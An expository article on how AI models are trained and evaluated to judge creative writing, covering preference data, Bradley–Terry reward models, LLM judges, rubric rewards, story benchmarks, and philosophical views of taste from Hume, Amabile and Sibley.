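# How AI systems learn to judge creative work when readers disagree about what is good

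## How a model is trained on human judgements of creative work

Most language models that write or grade fiction learn what counts as good from records of what people preferred. Developers collect judgements of stories or poems, turn them into a score, and train the model to produce work that scores well. The model's evaluative target is whatever developers train it to treat as good, such as an average rating, a list of criteria, or one reader's taste. In creative work the target is usually diffuse, meaning that people do not agree on how to define it and no test settles whether a text meets it.

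People who assemble training data from readers' preferences usually keep the vote count, or only the winner, and drop the reasons. For example, four people might read two short stories and say which they prefer. In one, a woman returns to the fishing town where she grew up to sell her late father's boat to a company that is buying up the harbour. The other is a comic story about a wedding. An editor picks the harbour story for its sentences, a retired deckhand picks it because he will read anything about boats, and a student who left a similar town at eighteen picks it because she recognises herself in it. A union organiser picks the wedding story because the harbour story presents the buyout as if nobody were responsible for it. The data would show only that the harbour story won, and perhaps that the vote was three to one.

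### From predicting text to comparing it

Before a model learns from human judgements, it goes through pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, across an enormous body of text. It picks up grammar, genre and many facts this way, but it only continues text. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which after pretraining completed a phrase about the US president in 2006 with the right name and then continued with unrelated scraps of web page. A further round of training on sample requests and replies gets a model to respond to a request such as "write me a story about a harbour", but neither stage involves comparing two stories.

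The model learns from preference pairs, each consisting of two texts, usually written to the same prompt, and a record of which one a person preferred. Some studies ask raters how strongly they prefer one text, for instance on an eight-step scale, but developers commonly reduce the answer to a winner and a loser before training.

For *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2026) built a large set of such pairs from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where users post stories in reply to prompts and others upvote them. One prompt asked for a twist ending in fifty words or fewer. In the winning entry, a singer bows to thunderous applause, then opens the shampoo and starts washing her hair. In the losing entry, Satan defeats God for good and smears the blood over an asylum's walls.

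To turn votes into usable pairs of stories, Fein and colleagues dropped stories with fewer than ten upvotes and pairs whose counts differed by less than 25%. They kept a pair only if the story with more upvotes was posted later, since an earlier story has longer to collect votes. The longer story still won 65% of the time, so they removed pairs until length no longer predicted the winner. That left 43,827 pairs for training and 2,480 for testing.

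### The Bradley–Terry formula and the reward model

To get from pairs to scores, developers generally use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that two statisticians published in 1952. It gives each text a number r and sets the chance that a reader prefers text A to text B at

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Suppose the harbour story has a score of 2.1 and the wedding story 1.0. The gap is 1.1. Since exp(−1.1) is about 0.33, the chance that a reader picks the harbour story is 1/(1 + 0.33), or 75%. Scores of 12.1 and 11.0 would give the same 75%, because the formula uses only the gap.

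Developers can't observe the scores directly, so they estimate them by maximum likelihood, which means finding the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If each of the four readers has probability p of picking the harbour story, then the recorded choices, three for it and one against, have probability p × p × p × (1 − p). This is 0.063 at p = 0.5, 0.105 at p = 0.75 and 0.073 at p = 0.9. The maximum is at p = 0.75, which the formula converts to a score gap of log 3, or about 1.1.

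Fitting a separate number to each story gives no score for a story that nobody has voted on, so a reward model computes the score from the text instead. It is typically a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one score in place of the next word. For each pair in the data, the training procedure calculates a penalty, −log P(chosen text preferred), and adjusts the model's weights to reduce it. The penalty is 0.29 if the model gave the reader's actual choice a 75% chance and 1.39 if it gave that choice a 25% chance, so choices to which the model assigned a low probability have the most effect on the weights.

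A reward model's score means nothing by itself, so *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, recommends testing the model on comparisons kept out of training. The best reward model that Fein and colleagues trained gave the higher score to the winning story in 78% of the LitBench test pairs. It had 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

The researchers also tested the model on five outside sets of writing comparisons, which mostly compare edited drafts of machine-written text. It was right between 47% and 54% of the time on four of them, which is about chance, and 67% of the time on the fifth. Some of the drop may come from the change of material, since the model had trained on whole stories by human authors. Even so, the 78% figure is the model's accuracy at predicting one forum's votes, not a general measure of literary judgement.

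### Training the writer

The last step is reinforcement learning. The writing model produces stories for a prompt, and the reward model scores them. The training algorithm changes the writing model's weights to make the word choices in high-scoring stories more probable and those in low-scoring stories less probable. This repeats over many batches of prompts. The whole process, from collecting preferences to this step, is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

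At this step, the writing model is trained using an estimate of what readers would choose, without readers taking part. The estimate can fail once the model's stories stop resembling the texts in the preference pairs. Lambert calls the reward signal a proxy at best. As a precaution, developers usually keep a frozen copy of the writing model from before this step. They measure how far the new model's word probabilities have moved from the copy's (the KL divergence) and subtract a multiple of that distance from the reward.

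Fein and colleagues tested their reward model on machine-written stories but did not use it for training. They had two OpenAI models write stories for 40 of the forum's prompts, then used the reward model to pick the best and worst story for each prompt. Online workers compared the two stories, with 10 to 13 people judging each pair. They preferred the story the reward model had ranked best 56.4% of the time, which is better than chance but a small margin given that each pair contained its highest- and lowest-ranked stories.

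### Verifiable rewards, LLM judges and rubrics

Training is simpler in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the model's answers and no reward model is needed. If the model is asked for the sum of the prime numbers below 20, the program can return a reward of 1 if the reply contains 77 and 0 otherwise. If the model is asked for a function that computes Fibonacci numbers, the program can run the function and compare its output with known values. These are called verifiable rewards. Lambert reports that many teams using them dropped the KL penalty, partly because the reward was harder to exploit.

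Fiction has no equivalent check for quality. Lambert illustrates the difference with two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, one by Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and one by OpenAI's GPT-4o, and asks which is better. A program can easily check some properties of a poem, such as whether every sentence starts with the letter g when the prompt demands it, but a dull poem can pass that check.

Even where answers can be checked for correctness, those checks may not predict which answers people prefer. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to predict which answers people accepted on a mathematics forum. Programs that tested correctness reached an AUC of at most 0.55. AUC is the chance of ranking a preferred text above one that was not preferred, so 0.5 is guessing. People on the forum evidently wanted something that those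 programs did not measure.

Developers often use another language model to judge work that a program cannot check. An LLM judge receives one or more texts with instructions for assessing them, and returns a score or a winner. Of the off-the-shelf judges that Fein and colleagues tried, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, agreeing with the Reddit vote on 73% of pairs. Such judges can favour a text because of where it appears in the prompt, so the team ran each pair in both orders.

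The instructions matter a good deal because they define what counts as the better story. In one prompt, Fein and colleagues told the judge to compare imagery, tension, pattern, energy and insight. In another, they asked only which story would get more upvotes on Reddit. The same judge could reasonably pick different winners, since the first prompt requires a literary opinion and the second a forecast.

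A rubric is a written list of criteria. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) uses one for short fiction that covers originality, coherence, plot and the avoidance of clichés, with a reminder that longer stories are not necessarily better. Its last item, "overall preference", leaves the judge to decide what makes a story good. The Bradley–Terry formula then turns 280 of the judge's comparisons into ratings for two competing writing models. Developers can also use rubric scores as the reward in training.

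Lambert's rule of thumb is that preference data from an LLM judge is less noisy than data from people, but more biased. Collecting more judgements from the same LLM will not remove a bias they all share.

### Where human judgements come from

Some judgements are elicited: a researcher pays raters to compare or score texts. Others are found, meaning that somebody observes a preference people have already expressed for their own purposes. Spangher and colleagues used only found judgements, 317 million of them, on 2.8 million texts in seven fields, fiction among them. They sort them by who did the judging:

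- Crowds vote. For fiction this means upvotes on stories and follower counts.
- Gatekeepers accept or reject. Publishers offer book deals, and forum moderators remove posts.
- Juries and editors select a few works from a large pool, for awards or for a magazine's list of picks.

Found judgements are plentiful and come from people who had their own reasons to care, but the circumstances in which people made them also affect them. Fein and colleagues concede that upvotes are influenced by the hour of posting, social dynamics on the forum and the author's existing reputation. A vote total also does not record who voted or why, so it does not distinguish the editor from the deckhand.

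A researcher who asks readers for judgements can choose the readers, hide the author's name and ask everyone the same question, but the setting may shape their answers. Lambert lists as an open question whether paid raters follow their instructions or their own values. Spangher and colleagues add that people under observation tend to report the preferences they can put into words, which would be a particular problem if much of literary taste is hard to express.

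### Noisy, plural and contested targets

The three-to-one vote for the harbour story has at least two explanations. All four readers may share a standard by which the harbour story is somewhat better, so that any of them would pick it three times out of four, and the organiser happened to pick the wedding story this time. Or each reader may have a settled standard of their own, and the organiser would pick the wedding story every time. The recorded choices and the fitted gap of 1.1 are the same in both cases.

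When readers share a standard but apply it imperfectly, their judgements are noisy, and collecting more of them helps because the errors tend to cancel. Readers may also disagree because they consistently apply different standards. More judgements then give a more exact picture of the mix of readers, but a single score fitted to all of them can blur opposing tastes or cancel them out.

Sun, Xu and Wei observe in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) that the standard procedure trains one reward model on everyone's choices, which assumes that people are alike enough for one objective to represent them. They instead write the Bradley–Terry formula with a separate reward function r_i for each type of reader i. This lets types differ in what they prefer, while the formula's probabilities still allow for noise within each type.

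A target is contested when people disagree about which standard should count. The organiser may think the editor is wrong to overlook how the story treats the buyout, while the editor may think the politics are irrelevant. Fitting a separate function to each of them would predict both their choices but wouldn't settle their disagreement. The Bradley–Terry formula has no term for whose verdict should train the model, so somebody still has to decide.

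Noise and plurality can be separated, at least in principle, by asking the same person again. If the organiser gives a different answer next month, that suggests noise, while the same answer on several occasions suggests that she has a standard of her own. Elicited studies can include such repeats, but vote totals generally cannot supply them, and analysts often don't separate the two. Spangher and colleagues, who are trying to isolate the part of preference that people share, put "noise & personal preference" into a single leftover term. Real data may well contain noise, plurality and dispute together, in proportions nobody has measured.

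Five views of what a creative system should learn start from different guesses about those proportions:

- Readers share a standard, and averaging enough of their judgements recovers it.
- Quality breaks down into criteria that people can write out and a judge can apply.
- Each readership has its own standard, and a system should learn them separately.
- Admired works are a better teacher than ratings, so a system should learn by imitating them.
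- Literary value is made in dispute, which leaves no fixed target to learn.

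## First view: readers share a standard that averaging can recover

On the first view, the four people who read the harbour story were all judging the same quality, with varying success. The deckhand will read anything about boats and the student saw her own town in the story, so their verdicts also reflect things besides that quality. With enough readers, these other influences should cancel out, and the average should be a good estimate of how well written the story is. The matching training method is a pooled reward model, which learns from everyone's preferences together as if they came from one person.

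### Hume's critics and Amabile's judges

The philosopher David Hume gave the classic version of the argument in his essay "Of the Standard of Taste" (1757). He agreed that beauty is a feeling in the reader and not a property of the poem, but he thought some people's feelings were a better guide than others'. He borrowed an example from *Don Quixote* in which two men taste wine from a cask. One notices a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron, and everyone laughs at them. But both men were right, because when the cask is empty, there is an old key on a leather strap at the bottom.

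Hume wanted the joint verdict of good critics rather than a vote of all readers, since the people who laughed were in the majority. Good critics have sound sense, notice fine detail, have practice in judging the art in question, compare many works and put prejudice aside. He thought such people were rare, and he accepted that even they would differ in some ways because of temperament, age or the customs of their country. A reader might prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty without being mistaken at any age.

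A common complaint is that this is circular, since we seem to recognise good critics by whether they like good books. Hume answered that whether a critic is practised, attentive and unprejudiced is a question of fact. People can settle it, at least in principle, without first agreeing about the book.

In 1982 the psychologist Teresa Amabile turned a similar idea into a laboratory procedure, the consensual assessment technique. She defined a work as creative to the extent that observers familiar with the field independently agree that it is. The judges work alone, see the pieces in different random orders and rate them against each other instead of against an ideal. The researcher gives them no criteria and does not train them to agree, so any agreement has to come from what they already know. Amabile tried the method on collages and short poems.

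Hume thought that good critics agree because they all respond accurately to the work. Amabile instead defines creativity by the judges' agreement, so by her definition the whole panel cannot be wrong. Fein and colleagues cite her findings as a reason to expect that stories contain a signal of quality that a model can learn, even if nobody has written it down.

### Why an average can be more reliable than its judges

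The statistical argument starts by splitting each judge's rating into a part that all the judges share and a remainder peculiar to that judge. If two judges' ratings correlate at r, the shared part accounts for a fraction r of the variation in one judge's ratings, and the remainder for 1 − r. Averaging k judges leaves the shared part as it was and divides the variance of the remainder by k. The shared fraction of the average is therefore

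R = r / (r + (1 − r)/k) = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

This is the Spearman–Brown formula, which Charles Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910. R is the reliability of the average, meaning the expected correlation between this panel's averages and those of another panel of the same size.

Suppose judges correlate at only 0.3, so any two often disagree. For ten judges, the formula gives 0.3/(0.3 + 0.07), or 0.81. For four it gives 0.63, and for forty, 0.94. If the correlation were 0.1, it would take 36 judges to reach 0.8. People who hold this view can therefore accept that two readers will often disagree about a story and still expect two panels to rank a set of stories similarly.

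The formula treats a settled personal taste the same as a slip of attention. The union organiser's objection to the harbour story goes into the remainder whether or not she would repeat it next month. An average can therefore be reliable even when readers differ a great deal. When judges' ratings correlate with one another at 0.3, the average of ten judges' ratings correlates at only about 0.49 with those of an eleventh.

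The remainders also have to be independent. If all ten judges learned to write on the same course, the formula counts the habits they picked up there as part of the shared standard, and adding more graduates of the course will not remove those habits.

Reward models are seldom trained on ten judgments of every story, so they average mostly across texts. If one reader picks a story because of the boats and another picks a different story because of the wedding, the two choices push the model's weights in unrelated directions. A preference that recurs across thousands of comparisons pushes the weights repeatedly in the same direction.

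### Learning the standard from votes

LitBench, the set of story pairs from Reddit, is a large-scale attempt to recover readers' shared standard from their votes. The best model that Fein and colleagues trained on it beat every ready-made judge they tried.

The researchers also tested how much cleaning the data had mattered, using small models with 1 billion parameters. They trained one on 395,000 pairs without controlling for when the stories were posted, and its accuracy levelled off at 65%. Another, trained on 1.03 million pairs with that control but no correction for length, reached 70% and usually picked the longer story. Both did worse than a model of the same size trained on the far smaller cleaned set.

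This fits the statistical argument, because posting time and length push many votes in the same direction, so their effects do not cancel out. However, the researchers cleaned the test pairs in the same way, which gives the model trained on cleaned data some advantage.

Fein and colleagues studied what voters preferred using a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks a text's numerical representation into features that people can try to label. A simple model using 32 such features predicted 61.2% of held-out results. Stories did better if they showed the protagonist's inner thoughts, broke the fourth wall or had witty or dark dialogue. They did worse if they stayed closely inside a first-person narrator's perspective or stopped to explain an invented world. Fein and colleagues take this as evidence that the votes track aspects of writing quality. Some of these features might please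 most readers, but the preference for breaking the fourth wall looks more like the taste of one forum.

The test with new readers gave weaker support, since they agreed with the reward model only 56.4% of the time. Averaging would make agreement look higher. If every choice independently had a 56.4% chance of matching the model's, a majority of 11 readers would agree with the model about two times in three.

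Some researchers now measure other models against one trained on such votes. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (October 2026) uses a 32-billion-parameter model trained on Reddit story votes as its "gold" judge. The paper acknowledges that its main result holds only relative to that judge. The models under test belong to the same Qwen3 family as the judge and were trained on labels derived from it, so they may agree with it because of shared tendencies rather than because they predict readers well.

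### Learning it from labelled stories and professional edits

*StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test called StoryRMB, in which a model picks the best of four stories written from the same premise. The test has 1,133 sets of four, and guessing would score 25%. The researchers scored stories on coherence, creativity, characterisation, fluency and relevance to the premise, but based the rankings on a separate overall score.

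In 624 of the sets, language models wrote all four stories, and four other language models ranked them. Their rankings matched poorly in 230 sets, so human annotators ranked those from scratch. In the other 394, the annotators only checked the combined machine ranking, which stood if they could not decide.

The remaining 509 sets each include one story by a human author. The researchers assumed that this story was the best and asked annotators to confirm it, dropping another 91 sets where the annotators were unsure. StoryRMB therefore records annotators' agreement with a proposed answer more often than the independent judgments that Amabile's procedure requires.

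The best ready-made model, GPT-4o, picked the right story 66.3% of the time. Xia and colleagues then trained reward models, called StoryReward, on about 100,000 pairs. The better one, a Qwen3 model, improved from 53.5% before training to 75.0% after.

About 6,000 of those pairs compared two human stories by how many people had read them on Douban, a Chinese platform. About 30,000 matched a human story with a machine rewrite that had, for example, a changed ending or altered motives. When the researchers replaced the Douban pairs with an equal number of pairs made by a simpler method, accuracy fell to 73.9%. Replacing the rewrite pairs in the same way lowered it to 69.9%. The Douban pairs contributed less to accuracy, but there were also fewer of them.

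An earlier model, trained only on comparisons between human and machine stories, scored below 30%. The researchers suspect it learned to recognise surface differences in the prose rather than judge the stories.

In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) object to ordinary preference pairs because the two texts may differ in many ways and may both be bad. They instead use 1,282 pairs, each containing a machine-written paragraph of 150 to 400 words and a version edited by a professional writer. The edited version counts as the better one, and each version also has a quality score from 1 to 10. Since both versions share a subject, a reader's fondness for that subject should matter less. They used 1,000 of the pairs for training.

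To test the resulting reward models, the researchers combined five existing datasets into the Writing Quality benchmark, which contains 4,729 judgements. Experts labelled four of the datasets, and a crowd of chatbot users labelled the fifth. General-purpose language models scored below 50% or only a few points above it, while the best specialised model reached 74%. In a separate test on new texts, nine experienced writers agreed with the reward model's preferences 66% of the time. Agreement rose to 72.2% when the model's scores for the two texts differed by more than one point.

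Chakrabarty and colleagues also give an example of an unqualified judge. They showed a language model two versions of a humiliating dinner in a restaurant in Tours. One was by Annie Ernaux, who won the 2022 Nobel Prize in Literature. The other was by the model itself and spelled out that this was the moment when social class became visible. The model chose its own version and praised its emotional depth. A follower of Hume would say that adding more such judges to a panel does not help.

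### The objection from WritingPreferenceBench

Reward models might score well on ordinary tests because they can spot mistakes. Many test pairs contain a factual error, an unsafe reply or a text that ignores the instructions, and noticing these takes no literary taste. *Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li, Qu and colleagues, 2026) argues that current reward models have mostly learned to spot such faults. If this is right, using one to train a writing model would make its prose more correct but no more original or moving.

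To test this, they built WritingPreferenceBench from texts that 20 language models wrote in 51 categories, including poems, fantasy, advertisements and product manuals. An automatic filter removed about 15% of the texts for serious errors. Eleven annotators then scored texts from 0 to 3, with 3 meaning creative enough to publish.

The researchers kept a pair if at least two of three annotators favoured the same text, the scores differed by at least one point, and the texts had no large confounding difference, such as in length. This left 1,200 English pairs and 600 Chinese ones. Ordinary reward models, which output only a score, averaged 52.7% accuracy, although such models reach 95% on objective tasks in a standard benchmark. Language models acting as judges averaged 53.9%.

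The abstract contrasts the 52.7% with 81.8% for generative reward models, which write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. The full results are less tidy:

| Reward model | Output | English accuracy (%) | Chinese accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AceMath-7B | Score only | 46.8 | 53.5 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | Score only | 62.6 | 55.6 |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | Score only | 53.1 | 52.0 |
| Skywork-Gemma-2-27B | Score only | 46.8 | 51.2 |
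| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | Reasoning, then verdict | 56.8 | 50.3 |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | Reasoning, then verdict | 62.5 | 62.6 |
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | Reasoning, then verdict | 81.8 | 73.3 |

Only one model scores 81.8%, and only in one language. The other two generative models score between 50.3% and 62.6%, and all three average about 65% across both languages. RM-Mistral-7B, an ordinary reward model, scores 62.6% on 1,200 pairs in English, as high as the second-best generative model. That is far above chance, but the 52.7% average for ordinary reward models obscures it.

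The data may also contain an error. AceMath-7B and Skywork-Gemma-2-27B have identical English results in seven of eight genres and differ by one point in the eighth. Two unrelated models, one nearly four times the size of the other, are unlikely to match this closely by chance, so one row may be a copy of the other. Leaving out either row raises the average for ordinary reward models only to 53.5%, which doesn't change the main finding.

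The researchers also stress how much accuracy varies by genre. AceMath-7B, for instance, gets 18.2% on Chinese poetry and 61.5% on Chinese role-playing. But nearly all the Chinese poetry scores are multiples of one eleventh, which suggests that the genre had only about 11 pairs.

Length is a more serious problem. The preferred English texts average 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840, although the medians are closer, at about 960 and 790. A model could therefore gain some accuracy by favouring longer texts without judging the writing, and this may account for part of the 81.8%.

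The benchmark's rule for keeping pairs excluded those with close scores and those where no two annotators favoured the same text, although a pair with one dissenter could stay in. The benchmark therefore tests whether models can follow a majority when the scores clearly differ. It cannot show how often readers agree about creative writing in general, because many disagreements were removed before testing began.

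Newer judges have not done much better. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested eight set-ups, including GPT-5.2 and Kimi-K2.6, on a sample of the same pairs. The set-ups averaged 57.8%, and giving them written criteria made almost no difference overall. The way the texts were presented also strongly affected some of them. GPT-5.2 changed its preference in 46% of pairs when the researchers swapped the order of the texts.

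### How holders of the view can reply

Supporters of this view can reply that poor judgment by some models is not evidence against a shared standard. AceMath-7B is a reward model for mathematics, and the other three ordinary models were built for general use, so none of them had the practice that Hume required. Reward models trained specifically on writing did much better on LitBench, StoryRMB and the Writing Quality benchmark. The one high score on WritingPreferenceBench also supports this view, unless length explains it, because no model could predict the annotators' choices so well if those choices had no pattern.

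But training alone does not always close the gap. In *Rewarding Creativity*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) tested models on 500 story pairs labelled by professional screenwriters. Ordinary Bradley–Terry reward models scored 51.8% to 54.1%, even after training on story preferences. A generative reward model that learned to analyse both stories before choosing scored 68.3% on the same pairs.

Li and colleagues then trained a writing model with each kind of reward model, otherwise using the same method. Human judges preferred the stories from the model trained with the generative reward model 62.7% of the time. The screenwriters' choices evidently had a pattern that the ordinary reward models missed. This suggests that a score near chance can reflect a weakness in the reward model rather than a lack of agreement among readers.

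Written reasoning is less clearly the remedy. On LitBench, a generative model that only named the winner did about as well as the Bradley–Terry model, and adding written reasoning lowered its accuracy from about 78% to 72%. On *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of varied preferences, one ordinary reward model scored higher on writing than a generative verifier, 67.7% against 62.4%. The best design probably depends on the texts, the labels and the training, and none of these results settles whether readers share a standard.

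The standards these systems learned do not carry over well from one test to another, which is a harder problem for this view. The LitBench model was close to chance on four of the five Writing Quality datasets. The Writing Quality reward model scored 24.0% on StoryRMB, where random guessing would score 25%. If the projects had all recovered one shared standard, their models should have done better on each other's tests.

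One explanation is the difference between the texts. The Writing Quality model learned from single paragraphs, while StoryRMB's stories average about 3,000 words, and skill at judging sentences may not extend to plots. We can't rule this explanation out from these results, because each project used different texts as well as different judges. Having forum voters, screenwriters and editors all judge the same stories would help test it.

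Another explanation is that the judges are not equally good. A follower of Hume could say that professional editors come closer to the true standard than people voting casually on a forum. If so, somebody has to choose the judges before averaging their verdicts. The Spearman–Brown formula cannot help with that choice, since a panel with a shared prejudice can be as reliable as a panel of good critics. Amabile's requirement that judges know the field narrows the choice, but professional editors and regular readers of a fiction forum could both claim to meet it.

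## Second view: quality can be broken into written criteria

The second view holds that people can write down what they want from a story. Knowing what each group wants would help someone choose between forum regulars and professional editors. An editor might ask for precise sentences and an ending that follows from earlier events, and a judge could then check a draft for each of these separately. The resulting rubric defines what counts as good, and an LLM judge usually applies it.

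### The case for rubrics

Anyone can read a rubric and object to it. If a reward model scores the harbour story below the wedding story, it is hard to find out why, because billions of weights produce the score. With a rubric, the union organiser could see that no item concerns who is responsible for the buyout, and ask for one to be added. A horror magazine and a children's book publisher could also use different rubrics without each collecting thousands of votes.

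Rubrics also replace one vague question with several narrower ones. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of the method, argues that this makes it possible to check quality where no program can verify the answer.

*Rubric Curriculum RL* makes the argument mathematically. Suppose a judge's overall preference between two stories depends on a weighted sum of their differences on 13 criteria, and the Bradley–Terry formula turns that sum into a choice. The choice then reveals little about any one criterion, such as dialogue, because the other twelve also influenced it. When the stories are closely matched, the information about dialogue is proportional to the square of its weight. If every criterion has a weight of 1/13, an overall comparison carries only 1/169 as much information about dialogue as a comparison of the dialogue alone. This assumes that overall quality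 is a weighted sum of criteria, which critics of rubrics would dispute.

### How a rubric becomes a reward

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, describe a procedure that much later work builds on:

1. People write the criteria, or a language model generates them, and each criterion gets a weight. Gunjal and colleagues had OpenAI models write 7 to 20 items for each prompt.
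2. The model in training produces several answers to the prompt, 16 in their experiments.
3. A judge model marks each answer against each item, giving 1 if the answer satisfies it and 0 if not.
4. A program combines the marks into one reward.
5. The training algorithm makes answers that score above the average for that prompt more probable, and those below it less probable.

If item j has weight w_j and mark c_j, the reward in step 4 is

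r = Σ w_j c_j / Σ w_j

A verifiable reward is the special case with only one criterion, which a program can check. Criteria can also be scored on a scale instead of as 0 or 1.

Developers can also give the judge the whole list and ask for one score from 1 to 10. This produced the best results for Gunjal and colleagues, who found fixed weights brittle and hard to tune. But it leaves the weighting to the judge, so part of the standard is hidden again.

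### Two weightings of the same drafts

Suppose the author of the harbour story has written two drafts. Draft A has the better sentences and leaves the buyout in the background. Draft B is plainer, but it includes the council meeting at which the harbour changed hands. A judge marks both out of ten on four items, and the editor and the organiser each propose weights:

| Criterion | Draft A | Draft B | Editor's weight | Organiser's weight |
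|---|---|---|---|---|
| The prose is precise and fresh | 9 | 6 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Events follow from one another | 7 | 8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| The work on the boats is accurate | 8 | 6 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| The story shows who is responsible for the buyout | 3 | 8 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

With the editor's weights, draft A scores 7.8 and draft B scores 6.6. With the organiser's weights, draft A scores 5.5 and draft B scores 7.4. The editor and the organiser could therefore agree on every mark in the table and still train the model to prefer different drafts.

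Equal weights are also a choice, and they give draft B a narrow win, 7.0 to 6.75. If the first three items have equal weights, draft B wins whenever the fourth has more than about 21% of the total. Leaving the fourth item out gives it a weight of zero, so whoever writes the list has already decided part of the weighting.

Weights do not always matter this much. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the labels that marked items as essential, important or optional, their model's score on a medical benchmark rose from 37.2% to 38.8%, a difference they considered minimal. A good medical answer can often satisfy every item. Weights matter more when improving a draft on one item tends to make it worse on another, as may often happen in fiction.

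### From medical answers to creative writing

Gunjal and colleagues tested their method on medicine and science. On HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with grading rubrics written by doctors, it improved scores by up to a relative 31% over training on a judge's direct 1–10 ratings. Using the same generic list of criteria for every prompt did worse because it missed what each question required.

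Some of their advantages would be hard to reproduce for fiction. Their rubrics worked better when the model generating them could see a reference answer, and a request for a story about a harbour has none. The trained model scored 35.9% when the rubrics were generated with a reference answer and 32.0% when they were generated without one.

Rubrics also made judges of every size more accurate, but each test pair consisted of an approved medical answer and a deliberately altered version of it. Spotting the altered answer is more like finding a fault than choosing between two competent stories. Chen and colleagues found almost no overall benefit from written criteria on pairs of creative texts.

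The Chinese company Moonshot used rubrics more broadly when it trained Kimi K2, a general-purpose model released in 2025. Moonshot first trained the model on preference data so that it could act as a judge. One instance of Kimi K2 then answered a wide range of prompts, including creative ones, and another compared the answers in pairs against rubrics. The blog post *How Kimi K2 RL'ed Qualitative Data to Write Better* (2025) presents this as evidence that even rough categories can be useful for training on qualitative tasks.

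The core rubric covered clarity and relevance, conversational fluency, and an objective tone. Moonshot's staff wrote more criteria for particular kinds of request. The judge could weigh most criteria against what it had already learned about good answers, and Moonshot kept updating the judge on tasks with checkable solutions.

Kimi K2 won 85% of its creative-writing comparisons on Arena-Hard, a benchmark judged by another language model. That result reflects all of its training, so it is hard to know how much the rubrics contributed. The rubrics' core items also describe a good assistant more than a good novelist. Moonshot acknowledges that its rules may favour confident answers in ambiguous cases, which could hurt a story whose narrator is unsure what she saw.

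*Igniting Creative Writing in Small Language Models* (Wei, Lu and colleagues, 2025) offers a more direct comparison. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write Chinese greetings, using either a reward model trained on preference data or an LLM judge guided by written principles. The judge led to better greetings and needed less human labelling. However, the researchers had also improved the judge through adversarial training, so the principles may not explain the whole difference. The result may also not extend to stories, which are much longer and less conventional than greetings.

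### Using the checklist only for constraints

A more cautious approach uses written criteria only for requirements with clear answers. *RLMR* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an advertising slogan that must start with X and have no more than 15 words. A reward model gives one slogan of 13 words a score of 8.9 and another of 16 words a score of 9.0, so training on that score alone would favour the slogan that breaks the rule.

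The method uses two models. The first, a Bradley–Terry reward model trained on 200,000 human comparisons, scores the quality of the writing. The second turns the prompt's requirements into a checklist and fails any draft that breaks even one of them. The program then subtracts a penalty from each failing draft's score, large enough to put it below the group's average however good the writing is.

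If k of n drafts fail, the penalty δ must be at least

δ = (n × r_max + n × γ − Σr) / (n − k)

Here r_max is the highest score among the failing drafts, Σr is the sum of all the original scores, and γ is how far below the average a failing draft must end up. Suppose three drafts score 8, 8 and 3, the second breaks a rule, and γ is 1. The penalty is (24 + 3 − 19)/2, or 4. The second draft's score drops from 8 to 4 and the average becomes 5, so training makes that draft less probable even though its original score tied for the highest. When every draft fails, the formula would divide by zero, so the method discards the group.

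Liao and colleagues compared several rewards on Qwen2.5-32B, an open model. WritingBench measures writing quality, with Claude 4 Sonnet as the judge, and IFEval measures how often a model follows checkable instructions:

| Training reward | WritingBench score | IFEval accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 6.14 | 83.36 |
| Quality score only | 7.05 | 80.41 |
| Checklist only | 5.73 | 82.77 |
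| Fixed average of the two | 7.13 | 84.04 |
| RLMR | 7.93 | 86.65 |

The abstract also reports a 72.75% win rate in comparisons by human experts, but the detailed results show lower rates. On 200 prompts, with ties counted separately, experts preferred RLMR to the quality-only model 45.5% of the time and to the fixed average 33.5% of the time. The higher figure presumably comes from a different way of counting ties.

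These results support combining a checklist with a measure of quality. They provide little evidence that criteria can define quality, because Liao and colleagues measured it with an ordinary pooled reward model.

### Sibley's objection

The philosopher Frank Sibley gave a reason to doubt that a checklist could fully capture quality. In *Aesthetic Concepts* (1959), he distinguished two kinds of remarks about art. Some require only normal senses and intelligence, such as that a novel has many characters or that a painting uses pale colours. Others require taste, such as that a poem is tightly knit or that a character never comes to life. Sibley argued that no list of remarks of the first kind, however long, can guarantee that a remark of the second kind is true.

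Sibley contrasted delicacy with intelligence. Being good at chess can count only in favour of calling somebody intelligent, and with enough facts like this, we can't reasonably deny that the person is. But a vase can have the pale colour and gentle curves typical of delicate things and still be insipid. Regular metre can make one poem powerful and another monotonous. He thought more precise words wouldn't solve this problem, since exactly the same colour can help one picture and spoil another.

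He did allow that plain features can rule a quality out. For example, a painting that consists of a few pale bars cannot be garish. *Aesthetic Appraisal*, a later essay, criticises how he describes these negative cases but agrees with the main claim and extends it to interpretations of a work as well as descriptions.

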